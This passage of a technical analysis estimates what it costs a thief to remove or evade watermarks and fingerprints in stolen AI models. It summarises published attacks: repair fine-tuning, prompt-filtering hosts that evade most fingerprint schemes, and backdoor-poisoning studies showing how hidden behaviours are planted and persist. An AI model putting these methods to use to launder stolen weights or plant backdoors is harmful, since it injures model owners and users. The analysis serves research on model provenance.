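A thief may also need more data than a published method's inventors reported. When Lu and colleagues ran laundering with 1,000 pictures, about three times the amount in most of its original tests, it removed only one of the ten marks. A basic form of REFIT's fine-tuning removed two. Researchers have some incentive to make rival methods look weak and may tune them less carefully than their own, but a thief using someone else's method could also tune it poorly.

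### Language models

REFIT's argument about motive fits small image classifiers because training one takes so little computing that the owner's main advantage over a thief is data. For large language models, enormous amounts of text are public, and the main obstacle to training is the price of the chips. A group with trillions of words of text could therefore still have a strong motive to steal a model.

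Text is also easier to use for repair than pictures are. A model learns from ordinary text by predicting the next token, so nobody has to label it. Instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers, takes more work to produce, but large public collections exist. (All this text may also strain Christ and colleagues' assumption that an attacker has limited knowledge of good text.)

*MEraser* used 300 examples from one such collection to erase secret prompts, then 600 normal examples from the same place to repair the model. These 900 public examples were enough to erase all three fingerprints tested. *MEraser* measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. In Llama-2-7B with instructional fingerprinting, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 17.3 during erasure and fell to 7.3 after repair, so the repair didn't fully undo the damage. For the other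 two fingerprints, the repaired model had a lower perplexity than the marked one.

A thief could also generate repair data by collecting the stolen model's answers to thousands of ordinary requests before changing the weights, then train the stripped copy on those answers to restore its old behaviour. Image researchers have done something similar by having the stolen model label or reconstruct pictures. The idea is plausible for language models, but there seems to be no published test of how much self-generated text they need after watermark removal.

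Self-written data could also preserve the mark. For example, Sun and colleagues' patterns of meaning appear in the model's normal answers about one field, so training on those answers would teach the patterns again. Chen and colleagues saw a hint of the same problem in images. The mark tended to survive better when they trained on the stolen model's probabilities for every class instead of only its top answer.

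Even clean repair data may not help against some newer designs. *SAME* (2026) marks a model with a private vocabulary. In its tests of deliberate removal, training on normal data to restore the model's usefulness appears to restore the mark too. *SELF* (2025) identifies models from mathematical properties of their weights. Its tests included attacks that changed the weights while also training on normal data to protect quality, but these substantially damaged the model and hardly altered the fingerprint. If those results hold up, more data of the same kind wouldn't let a thief remove the mark or fingerprint and keep the model useful. But both results come from the designers' own tests, and a better attack might need little data.

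In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mark a model by making it less likely to give certain answers it had already learned. They report that the mark survives "moderate" further fine-tuning. Instructional fingerprinting had also passed similar tests before *MEraser* removed it.

### Data a thief can't download

Public text can restore a model's general fluency, but its most valuable abilities may come from private data, such as medical records. Privacy rules and hospitals' reluctance to share make these records hard to get, and unrelated data may be a poor replacement. In a REFIT test on CIFAR-10 with no labelled pictures, repairing a model with one outside collection left it at 91.6% accuracy, while repairing it with another left it at 85.7%.

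Aiken and colleagues argue that a model stripped of its watermark is useless to a thief only if it performs worse than one trained from scratch on the thief's own limited data. They give medical data as a case where a damaged model would still be worth stealing. A hospital supplier with 300 scans might accept a stolen model that had lost five points of accuracy.

A developer with millions of customers can collect private feedback on which answers they prefer, and a thief can't copy those records from the weights. But the stolen model has already learned from that feedback, so the thief could save its answers before removing the watermark and train on them afterwards. That would probably restore common behaviour better than rare cases, which a modest sample of answers would miss.

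Reinforcement-learning environments could be harder to replace. Suppose a model learned to fix large programs by practising on thousands of private tasks with automatic scoring. The thief can ask the stolen model to attempt similar tasks, but can't easily tell good attempts from bad ones without the scoring system. For the same reason, the thief may not notice that removing the watermark has damaged this ability. There seem to be no published removal tests on a model trained this way, and the results for image classifiers and perplexity don't show how much data repairing the damage would take.

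### Putting a price on the data

To turn a data requirement into money, multiply each kind of data by what the thief would pay for it:

data cost = labelled examples × price each + unlabelled examples × price each + generated examples × price each

This sum is the data part of R, at the prices the thief would pay. Data the thief already has adds nothing, and free downloads add only the work of preparing them.

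Removing the mark with less data damages the model more, so the smallest data set that works may not be the cheapest for the thief. The cheapest option has the lowest total of data cost and lost value. Suppose a stolen model reads medical scans, and its accuracy follows the CIFAR-100 results in the first table. Labelled scans cost $200 each, suitable unlabelled pictures are free, and each point of accuracy is worth $1 million to the thief. These prices are invented, and the example leaves out compute and labour. The table for this example is in millions of dollars.

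| Labelled scans | Data cost | Value lost by stripping | Total for stripping | Value lost by training from scratch | Total for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| 15,000 | 3 | 1.1 | **4.1** | 11.2 | 14.2 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 25,000 | 5 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| 40,000 | 8 | −0.6 | 7.4 | 1.7 | **9.7** |

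The thief could remove the watermark without buying any scans, but buying 15,000 lowers the total cost of data and lost accuracy to $4.1 million. Without the stolen model, the thief's cheapest option is to train on 40,000 scans, at a total cost of $9.7 million. Removing the watermark therefore saves the thief more than $5 million, so the watermark fails.

Scarce or expensive data deters removal only when removal needs nearly as much data as training does, or when the thief has another replacement that doesn't need the data. If each scan costs $400, the lowest total cost of stripping the mark rises to about $6.4 million, but the lowest total cost of training rises to $15.2 million, so the thief saves almost $9 million by stripping. If nobody will sell the thief any scans, stripping costs $6.6 million in lost accuracy, but the thief can't train a replacement either.

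If a public service labelled scans as well as the stolen model does, a thief could buy 25,000 scans, label them with the service, and train a new model on them. This would cost $6.2 million plus fees, so stripping the mark instead would save the thief about $2 million.

For the language-model marks that *MEraser* erased, the cost of data hardly affects the result. At $100 each, 900 expert-written examples would cost $90,000. If the stolen model wrote them instead, at 500 tokens each and $45 per million tokens, they would cost about $20. In the earlier example with a cheap open model, the thief saved $50 million, and each of the 900 examples would have to cost over $55,000 to use that up. Data could matter more for specialised tasks. If repairing a model's programming ability took 50,000 private tasks at $1,000 each, the data alone would cost $50 million.

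## Measuring the capability lost, and evasion without removal

Removing a watermark takes compute and data, and it also lowers the model's quality, a loss the earlier rule calls ΔV. This loss is easy to measure in an image classifier, which does one task and has one accuracy score, so Lukas and colleagues could set a limit of five percentage points. A language model does thousands of tasks, and a thief who damages the model may not find out which tasks it now does worse until customers complain.

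### What an average hides

Researchers usually measure the damage to a language model by its perplexity or its average score on a few benchmarks. In their work on evasion, Nasery and colleagues used four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and TriviaQA (short factual answers). They divided the model's average accuracy under attack by its average without the attack, so a "utility" of 95% means a 5% relative loss in average accuracy. The invented scores below show how three different kinds of damage can give almost the same utility.

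| Benchmark | Before | Slight damage everywhere | Damage to factual recall | Damage to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80 | 76 | 80 | 80 |
| GSM8K | 85 | 81 | 85 | 85 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 35 | 33 | 35 | 25 |
| TriviaQA | 60 | 57 | 47 | 60 |
| **Utility** | **100%** | **95%** | **95%** | **96%** |

GPQA-Diamond has four answer choices per question, so random guessing scores 25%. In the last column, the model has lost all its measured ability in science, but its utility has fallen by only 4%. That loss would make the model useless to a thief who sells to chemists, though a thief who sells translations wouldn't notice it.

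Rarer skills can disappear with even less effect on the average. If 1% of test questions involve reading shipping contracts, a model that loses this skill completely loses at most one point. The loss therefore depends on what the thief wants the model for:

ΔV = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + v₃d₃ + …

Here v₁ is what the first job is worth to the thief, d₁ is the share of that value the damage destroys, and so on for the other jobs. A plain average ignores what each job is worth. Nobody seems to have published tests of rare skills after watermark removal.

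Nasery and colleagues found uneven damage across their four benchmarks. TriviaQA was the most sensitive because their methods interfere with the first few words of a reply, which in TriviaQA are often the whole answer. In a long calculation, the model has time to recover from an odd opening. Larger models lost less capability than smaller ones, so a frontier model might lose even less, although the largest model they tested had only about 8 billion weights.

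### A host who filters the model

The damage on TriviaQA came from evading the fingerprint, not removing it. Nasery and colleagues imagine a host who has the stolen weights and sells access to the model, while the owner can only send the model questions. The host knows how the fingerprinting scheme works and can inspect or modify the model, but doesn't know the random choices behind the owner's secret prompts.

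The host also has no equally good second model, which could otherwise rewrite every answer.

The researchers attacked ten schemes on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with about 1 billion or 8 billion weights. The schemes fall into three groups:

- Six train or edit the model to give preset replies to secret prompts. The model is usually much more certain of a preset reply than of an ordinary one, which helps the host to find and change it.
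- Three search for strings of odd tokens that trigger a particular reply. Hardly any real customer would type such strings, so a small language model can pick them out and the host can refuse to answer.
- One makes the model favour certain words when it answers questions in a chosen field, such as health. The habit leaks into other answers, where the host can learn part of it and counteract it.

The model's excessive certainty is hard to avoid, because ordinary fine-tuning is more likely to erase the preset replies if the owner trains them less firmly. Making this kind of mark harder to remove may therefore make it easier to evade.

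### Reading the trade-off curve

The more aggressively a host interferes with the model's replies, the more of the mark it hides and the more it harms ordinary answers. Nasery and colleagues ran each attack at several settings and plotted how much utility the model kept against the share of secret prompts that no longer produced a recognised reply. A scheme resists evasion well if no setting hides most of the mark while keeping utility high.

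The owner should judge a scheme by its worst point on this curve, because the host chooses the setting. The worst point is where a known attack keeps the most utility while evading enough prompts to avoid a claim. If the owner claims the model when more than m of M prompts match, the host has to evade at least a share 1 − m/M of them. With 16 prompts and a claim at five or more matches, that share is 75%.

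In the headline results, evasion succeeded on 94–100% of prompts for nine schemes and on 65% for the tenth. Some of these figures come from the strictest matching rule, which is the easiest to evade. The table gives results for more lenient checks where the researchers tested them.

| Scheme | What counts as a match | Prompts evaded | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprinting | Keyword anywhere in the reply | 100% | Under 5% |
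| Chain&Hash | Preset text anywhere | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | Preset text anywhere | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Close overlap with the preset text | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | Preset text anywhere | About 90% | Up to 10% |
| EditMF | Keyword in any of four attempts | About 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | Almost none |
| ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | The host refuses the prompt | 100% | Almost none |
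| Domain-specific watermark | Statistical test on each reply | 65% | 8–10% |

Evading the watermark on 65% of prompts may not protect the host. For the domain-specific watermark, a reply counted as a match if an unmarked model would produce one like it less than 1% of the time. Out of 100 questions, an unmarked model should give about one match, but the attacked model still gave about 35, which an owner could use to support a strong claim. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that asking more questions helps the owner, but warn that the host might work out which field the questions come from and block it. Blocking a field such as health, however, would also lose the host its customers for health questions.

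EditMF teaches the model the names of heroes in invented novels. The Llama model still produced about five of the 16 names under attack, and a model not trained on them would be very unlikely to produce even one. Nasery and colleagues claim in their abstract to bypass all ten schemes completely, which is too strong for the domain-specific watermark and probably for EditMF on Llama.

The worst point also depends on how much evidence the owner can collect. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) tests marks in models that control robots. Smoothing the robot's movements gave the lowest average detection score for a single episode, 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pooling 64 episodes made detection almost perfect. In one test, clipping the movements hid the mark but also made the robot worse at its tasks.

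Nasery and colleagues describe attacks that work on many current schemes, but they tested only chat models, not models that use tools or reason at length before answering. They also mostly checked each prompt once, with replies of up to 24 tokens. An owner who can ask more questions and read longer answers has a better chance of identifying the model than their figures suggest.

### Evasion in the cost comparison

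Running the filters takes little computing. A 1-billion-weight filter model adds about a seventh to the computing that a 7-billion-weight model uses to read a prompt, and a much smaller fraction for a frontier model. Apart from lost quality, the main drawback is probably the engineers' time required.

A watermark has to make both removal and evasion unprofitable. Suppose removal costs $390 million, as much as the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's final training run. Evading the watermark with filters costs $2 million and reduces the value of a $300 million model by 5%, or $15 million. A thief who saves $50 million by using the stolen model wouldn't pay for removal, but would accept a total cost of $17 million for evasion. A high removal cost therefore can't satisfy the retraining standard on its own.

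Evasion leaves the thief with more risk than a successful removal, because anyone who obtains the files can query the model without the filters. If the thief would lose $400 million when caught, a remaining chance of just over 8% of being caught would add the missing $33 million to the expected cost. This could deter a company that expects a lawsuit, even if its filters work perfectly.

Some designers now plan for filtering. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes that the host may block unusual prompts as well as fine-tune the model, and *Towards Secure Model Sharing with Approximate Fingerprints* (2025) proposes accepting approximate matches. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) spread a statistical signal through whole answers in a chosen domain, such as French. They report that the signal survives all common deployment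 scenarios, which is a weaker claim than saying it survives a host trying to hide it.

Evasion methods are improving too. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* describes a host that combines several models and uses voting to filter out suspicious replies. The host needs other useful models, but good open-weight ones are now easy to get.

### Fingerprints that outlasted their designers' attacks

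Filters don't help against someone who can inspect the weights. The two most relevant results come from fingerprints already present in a model as trained. These fingerprints can show that one model descends from another, but not which copy leaked.

*SELF* takes two weight matrices from each of a model's first eight layers, multiplies them together in two ways, and records the 256 largest singular values of one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the other. These numbers stay the same if someone rearranges the weights in certain ways that don't affect the output. The owner adds up the differences between two models' numbers and treats the models as related if the total is below 24. Unrelated models had totals of at least 34. Among the related models tested on Llama-2-7B, a heavily pruned version had the highest total, 23.3.

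Some of the best evidence for *SELF* comes from training that nobody intended as an attack. CodeLlama-7B is Llama-2-7B trained on another 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the original amount, and its distance from the original was only 12.7. The fingerprint therefore survived a removal ratio of about 25%, compared with the 0.003% tested in *OpenStamp*, although CodeLlama's developers had no reason to try to erase it.

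*SELF* tests deliberate attacks by a thief who knows exactly which weights the fingerprint uses, and these attacks badly damaged the model. After nine steps of training Llama-2-7B away from its own fingerprint, its distance from that fingerprint was still below 17. A second attack trained the model to imitate the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B. After 15 steps, its perplexity on one test had reached 4,071, but its fingerprint was still only about 6 from Llama-2's and 53 from Qwen's. *SELF* treats a perplexity of 60 or more as unacceptable, which is a lenient limit, since a much older type of network scores below 60.

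This attacker had complete knowledge but made a fairly short and crude attempt on a single model. The attack tried to move away from the original fingerprint by minimising one divided by the distance from it. The gradient of that objective shrinks with the square of the distance, so at a distance of 10 it is a hundredth as strong as at a distance of 1. When the attacker is also training on ordinary text, that training could soon outweigh the push away from the fingerprint. A slower attack with a better objective might change the fingerprint more while damaging the model less.

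Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measure how a model processes a set of private test inputs. Each layer turns one list of numbers, h, into another, and the researchers record the relative size of the change:

ρ_l = ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖.

They also record how ρ changes between neighbouring layers and how far the numbers have moved in total. Two models count as related if these measurements have a similarity of at least 0.5. In tests on 56 models from seven families, the method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones. A fingerprint that survives an attack is of little use if it also matches unrelated models, and at the same threshold the rival method *AttnDiff* (2026) wrongly linked 71% of the unrelated pairs.

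Tang and colleagues then attacked their own method on Falcon3-7b and Qwen3-1.7b. Their attacker knew the whole procedure except the owner's 200 test inputs, and used 200 inputs from another public collection instead. Over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning with a small add-on, similarity fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on the attacker's inputs, but never below 0.5 on the owner's. Stronger attacks mainly damaged the model.

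This attacker was persistent but had few resources. A real thief could fine-tune all the weights and use thousands of inputs from many collections, including the public collection the owner's inputs came from. Such an attack might generalize much better to inputs the thief hasn't seen. Tang and colleagues say stronger attacks still need study.

Secrecy mattered just as much in two tests of fingerprints that an owner checks by querying the model. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), an attacker who knew the secret prompts could evade detection completely, but nearly all copies remained detectable when the attacker knew only the general method. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), an attacker had half of the owner's prompts. Enough fine-tuning erased the fingerprints tied to those prompts but did not reliably erase the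 others. Querying a stolen model reveals the prompts to whoever hosts it, but a neutral expert with the weights can run the test without showing them to the thief.

In all four cases the designers ran the attacks themselves, and independent attackers may do better. A thief can also avoid a fingerprint in the weights by distilling the model. *SELF* correctly linked the merged model FuseLLM-7B to Llama-2-7B, which supplied its starting weights, but missed two other models that contributed only through their outputs.

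### Converting lost capability into time

The $15 million loss in the evasion example assumed that 5% less utility means 5% less value. An alternative is to ask how far back in time the damage sets the model. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for the best models has been rising by about 15 points a year, so

days lost = 365 × points lost ÷ 15,

or about 24 days for each point.

Suppose evasion lowers the stolen model's capability by two points, equivalent to 49 days of frontier progress. In the earlier example, the stolen model earned an extra $10 million a month until open models caught up. If they catch up 49 days sooner, the thief loses about $16 million. Adding $2 million for filters brings the cost of evasion to about $18 million, far less than the $50 million saving.

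The conversion is rough because progress comes in jumps. At 15 points a year, the average eight-point gap between open and closed models would equal more than six months of progress, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four months. If eight points are worth the whole $40 million difference between the stolen model and the open one, two points are worth $10 million instead of $16 million. The rate can also change. At 10 points a year, each lost point would equal about 37 days of progress.

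A 5% loss on four benchmarks can't be converted into index points, so a tester would have to run the damaged model on enough of the index's own benchmarks to give it a new score. No one seems to have published such a test for a stripped or filtered model. A loss of one or two points may also be too small to measure reliably, since even the average gap between open and closed models is uncertain by a few points.

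The index is an average, so it can miss the loss of a rare skill. A damaged model may also differ from an older model with the same score, for example by programming as well as ever while getting simple facts wrong. Some thieves need only a fixed level of skill. A 49-day loss doesn't matter to them unless it leaves the model unable to do the job, in which case the model is useless to them.

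## How the cost ratio changes as models grow

Most removal tests on language models use models with fewer than 10 billion weights, but the models developers most want to protect are much larger. The test results may not apply to these larger models if removal costs grow more slowly than training costs. The arithmetic suggests that they do, but it assumes that larger models need no more removal data, which researchers have barely tested.

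### Deriving the ratio

Two of the six operations per weight per token in the earlier rule of thumb are for reading the token, and the other four are for working out how to adjust the weights. Training N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) credits this formula to Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 work. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, N is the number of active weights.

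Removing a mark by fine-tuning the same model on d tokens takes about 6Nd operations, so

removal ratio = 6Nd ÷ 6ND = d ÷ D.

Here d counts the tokens in every pass, so training on 10 million tokens five times makes d 50 million. If the thief trains only a small add-on and freezes the original weights, each token takes about four operations per weight instead of six, and the ratio falls by a third.

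The formula is rough for small models. *Don't be lazy* (2025) points out that it omits the operations used for attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) and for converting tokens to and from numbers. For one deep, narrow model with 50 million weights, the paper's detailed count was 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly three times the 6ND estimate. Most of this error cancels in the ratio if the fine-tuning texts are about as long as the original training texts, because both then require the same extra work per token.

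Suppose a model has 70 billion active weights, the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and removing the watermark takes 50 million tokens. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, and rents for $2 an hour.

| | Original training | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 50 million |
| Operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
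| Chip-hours | 4.4 million | 14.6 |
| Cost | $8.75 million | $29 |

The ratio is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, or about one part in 300,000. The thief couldn't fine-tune the model on one chip, because fine-tuning every weight typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.1 terabytes here. Sixteen H100s would have enough memory and finish in about an hour.

### Why the ratio falls

Size affects the ratio only if it changes d or D. Developers usually train larger models on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that, to get the best model for a given amount of computing, a developer should increase weights and training tokens in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. If D is 20N and d stays the same, the ratio is d/(20N), which falls as 1/N.

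The table below follows that rule, with d fixed at 50 million tokens and the same chip prices.

| Weights | Training tokens | Training cost | Removal cost | Removal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | $8,200 | $3 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $820,000 | $29 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | $82 million | $290 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

When a model is ten times larger, removing the watermark is ten times as expensive and training is a hundred times as expensive, so the removal cost grows only as the square root of the training cost.

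The rule of equal growth is disputed. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that larger models do best with fewer tokens per weight. By its estimates, the best model size grows with the computing budget to the power 0.575, and the best number of tokens grows with the budget to the power 0.424. A model with ten times the weights would then need about 5.5 times the tokens, so the ratio would fall by a factor of 5.5 instead of ten.

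Developers also depart from both rules. The 70-billion-weight model in the first example was trained on over 200 tokens per weight, so its ratio is about a tenth of the one in the table above for that size. Some developers train every model in a family on the same text. D is then the same at every size, so the ratio doesn't fall as the models grow, even if d is constant.

### Tests on marked models

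This argument is weakest in assuming that d stays constant. Lukas and colleagues found that it did not in image classifiers. Attacks took a similar proportion of training time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so removal took far longer on ImageNet. The data needed for transfer learning rose from 10% of the training set to 39%.

They also found watermarks harder to remove on ImageNet. They suggest this is because the model and task are more complex and because attacks reduce accuracy more.

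These results are weaker evidence about size than they seem. The marks were harder to remove from the ImageNet network, but that network, a ResNet-50, is the smaller of the two, with about 26 million weights compared with about 36 million for the CIFAR-10 network. The researchers changed the task and the amount of data rather than scaling up the network. In both cases, attackers who modified the weights had a third of the training pictures. That is more pictures for ImageNet, so each pass of fine-tuning took longer whether or not removal needed the extra pictures. The larger data requirement comes from training a substitute model, which needs more examples to learn 1,000 classes than ten. It is little evidence of how many examples it takes to edit a mark out of existing weights.

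Language models allow a more direct comparison, but the results conflict. Nasery and colleagues marked Llama 3 models of about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights with secret prompts, then fine-tuned them all on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Roughly half the prompts survived at every size when each model had 8,192, but the smaller models kept more when each had 1,024. This surprised the researchers, who left the effect of size on retention to future work.

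In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that marks were slightly more vulnerable to fine-tuning in the smallest models. Some faded in models with 0.5 billion weights, while models with 3 and 7 billion kept nearly all of theirs. The researchers counted a mark as present if the reply became significantly more similar to the preset text, which is a fairly lenient test. Both larger sizes scored so close to 100% that the test couldn't show whether the 7-billion-weight models resisted fine-tuning better than the 3-billion ones.

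Other choices can matter as much as size. In an 8-billion-weight model, Nasery and colleagues' prompts survived fine-tuning 97% of the time, but only 77% when the researchers took extra steps to protect the model's general ability. *EverTracer* (2025) reports tests with 6,000 to 52,000 fine-tuning examples. One kind of mark almost disappeared, while the survival of instructional fingerprinting varied between model architectures and fell to zero in some tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3. If each example has 500 tokens, one pass of this ordinary fine-tuning over 52,000 examples uses 26 million tokens, less than the 50 million assumed above.

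None of these language-model tests measured how d changes with model size. To measure this, a tester would have to keep training models of different sizes until each one's score fell below the detection threshold, then compare how many tokens each needed. No published test seems to have done this, and the models tested so far are much smaller than frontier models.

### Evidence from planted behaviours and forgetting

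Research on backdoors offers an analogy, because a backdoor links a secret input to a preset response, as many black-box watermarks do. But developers in these experiments usually train the model for ordinary purposes, whereas a thief would be trying to erase the mark.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three sizes of model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which taught a hidden behaviour. They then put the models through ordinary post-training on clean data. For the more effective of two kinds of trigger, they report these results:

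| Weights | Test prompts that still set off the behaviour at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

The trend is steep, but it doesn't separate how well a model learned the hidden behaviour from how well it retained it, and the larger models may simply have learned it better. In the largest model, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so the later stages barely changed it. Counting any success in 32 tries also makes a weak behaviour look stronger than it would in a single query.

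Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. This held even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

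The cost of planting a behaviour therefore falls relative to retraining as models grow, as the arithmetic predicts for removal. Erasing a mark by fine-tuning also teaches the model new responses, so a near-constant number of examples could plausibly work for removal too. But removal may need more examples, because the thief usually doesn't know the secret prompts, while an attacker who plants a behaviour chooses its trigger.

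Training on ordinary text erases a planted behaviour much more slowly. Souly and colleagues planted a language-switching behaviour in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Pythia reads about 2 million tokens per step, so the clean training used at least 3.5 billion tokens, 70 times the number in the worked example. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Hubinger and colleagues that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they call the evidence on persistence inconclusive.

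Studies of ordinary forgetting are even less directly related to watermarking. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), small models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress during fine-tuning, while larger models lost less. A larger model might therefore retain its watermark better, which would raise d. It would also retain its useful abilities better, so the thief would have less damage to repair, which would lower d. Adding just 1% of pretraining data to the fine-tuning mix reduced forgetting, and a thief may be able to do the same with similar public text.

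The opposite trend is also possible. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) found that forgetting increases with the number of weights being fine-tuned and the number of training steps. Fine-tuning all of a larger model changes more weights, so a mark might fade faster. But a person can choose to train only some of a model's weights, so the number trained doesn't necessarily grow with the model's size.

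The ratio stays constant only if d grows as fast as D, and even that wouldn't help an owner whose mark is easy to remove from a small model. *MEraser* used 900 examples, or about 450,000 tokens at 500 tokens each, on models with around 7 billion weights. If a 70-billion-weight model needed ten times as many tokens, removal would still cost less than $3 in computing. Removal would have to use 15 trillion tokens to match the $8.75 million training run, so an owner needs a mark that takes far more work to remove at every model size.

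### What could make removal cost grow with training cost

A model could learn its mark throughout pretraining. If the mark became tied to most of the model's abilities, a thief might have to repeat much of the training to remove it. In the 70-billion-weight example, repeating a tenth of the training would raise the cost of removal from $29 to $875,000.

Adi and colleagues found that marks present from the start of training survived fine-tuning better, which gives this idea some support, as do Hu and colleagues' results. But both studies tested training that wasn't meant to remove the mark. A mark can appear in every batch of training data and still depend on a few weights that a thief could find and change. A developer also can't afford a separate pretraining run for each copy, so a mark learned during pretraining would be the same in every copy and couldn't show which one leaked.

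*Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) takes an approach that needs less compute, placing the mark in parts of the model that stay stable when someone modifies it. The paper reports that the mark survives fine-tuning, quantization and distillation. If those parts are also essential to the model's performance, erasing the mark would do damage that takes many tokens of training to repair. It is not yet known how many tokens that would take, or whether the number grows with model size.

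Removal also gets expensive if the only method that works is full distillation. For a student of the same size, that takes about 8Nd operations:

removal ratio = 8Nd ÷ 6ND = 4d ÷ 3D.

As d approaches D, the ratio rises to 4/3, and distilling the 70-billion-weight model would cost about $11.7 million. The ratio no longer falls with size, because a larger student needs more text.

A thief can reduce this cost by accepting a weaker model. Distilling the 70-billion-weight model into one with 7 billion weights, using 140 billion tokens, would take about 2.5 × 10²² operations. This would cost $35,000, or 0.4% of the cost of the original training run, but the smaller model would be much less capable.

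Some behavioural marks might survive even distillation. The patterns of meaning designed by Sun and colleagues did so in a test on a model with 3 billion weights. If this also holds for larger models, a thief would have to work out which field carries the mark and leave that field out, or find another way to change the marked behaviour.

A thief who can't tell whether the watermark is gone may try to remove it repeatedly. Making k attempts multiplies the cost ratio by k, but at $29 each, it would take 300,000 attempts to match the cost of the training run. Each attempt also needs testing and an engineer's time. At $500,000 a year, an engineer costs about $2,000 per working day, as much as the computing for nearly 70 attempts. Labour is therefore most of the cost of a cheap method, and there is no clear reason for it to grow in proportion to the model's size.

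### Heavy reinforcement learning

The formula d/D assumes that nearly all training consists of reading text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at tasks and then trains on the scored results. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N, so G tokens of this kind add 8NG to the bill. If the thief still needs only ordinary fine-tuning,

removal ratio = d ÷ (D + 4G/3).

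If the developer of the 70-billion-weight model also trained it on 15 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, the training cost would rise to about $20 million and the ratio would fall from 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The real training cost would be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text and because the tasks also require computing power.

Reinforcement learning could also raise the ratio if removing the mark damages the skills it taught. Suppose the thief has to repeat g tokens of it to restore them. Then

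removal ratio = (d + 4g/3) ÷ (D + 4G/3).

If restoring the skills took 1% of the original reinforcement learning, or 150 billion tokens, removal would cost about $117,000, roughly 4,000 times the original $29, and the cost ratio would be 0.57%. The thief would also need suitable tasks and a way to score them. If the repair needed grew in proportion to the original reinforcement learning, removal costs would rise with training costs.

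Fine-tuning on the stolen model's saved answers might take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Generating and training on each token takes about eight operations per weight with either method, but the thief might need far fewer tokens because the stolen model can already do the tasks.

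## How falling training costs lower what a watermark can protect

The removal ratio compares the cost of removing a watermark with the cost of the original training run, which the developer has already paid. A thief who has the weights compares the removal cost with the current cost of an equally capable model without a watermark. As that cost falls over time, the watermark protects the model less, no matter how hard it is to remove.

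By the earlier rule, the thief can risk pL by running the marked copy, pay R + ΔV + p′L to strip it, or give up the saving, S. If an unmarked copy would carry no risk of getting caught, the mark reduces the thief's gain by the cheapest of these:

min(pL, R + ΔV + p′L, S).

If a thief can build an equally good replacement model, S can't exceed the cost of building it, B. When B is $100 million, a watermark costs the thief at most $100 million, even if removing it would cost $1 billion. If B falls to $10 million, the same watermark costs the thief at most $10 million.

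### GPT-2, retrained for $73

OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) describes training a model that scores slightly higher across 22 benchmarks. Training took about three hours on one server with eight H100s and cost $73. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Karpathy attributes the drop to better chips, software, training algorithms and data.

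*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* tries to separate these causes, using an earlier replication that cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, the price of computing fell about tenfold. Training on better web text, once instead of about ten times, cut the number of operations by a factor of three. That leaves a factor of a little over two for software that makes fuller use of the chips. These figures are rough, and some of the inputs could be off by a factor of four, according to the post.

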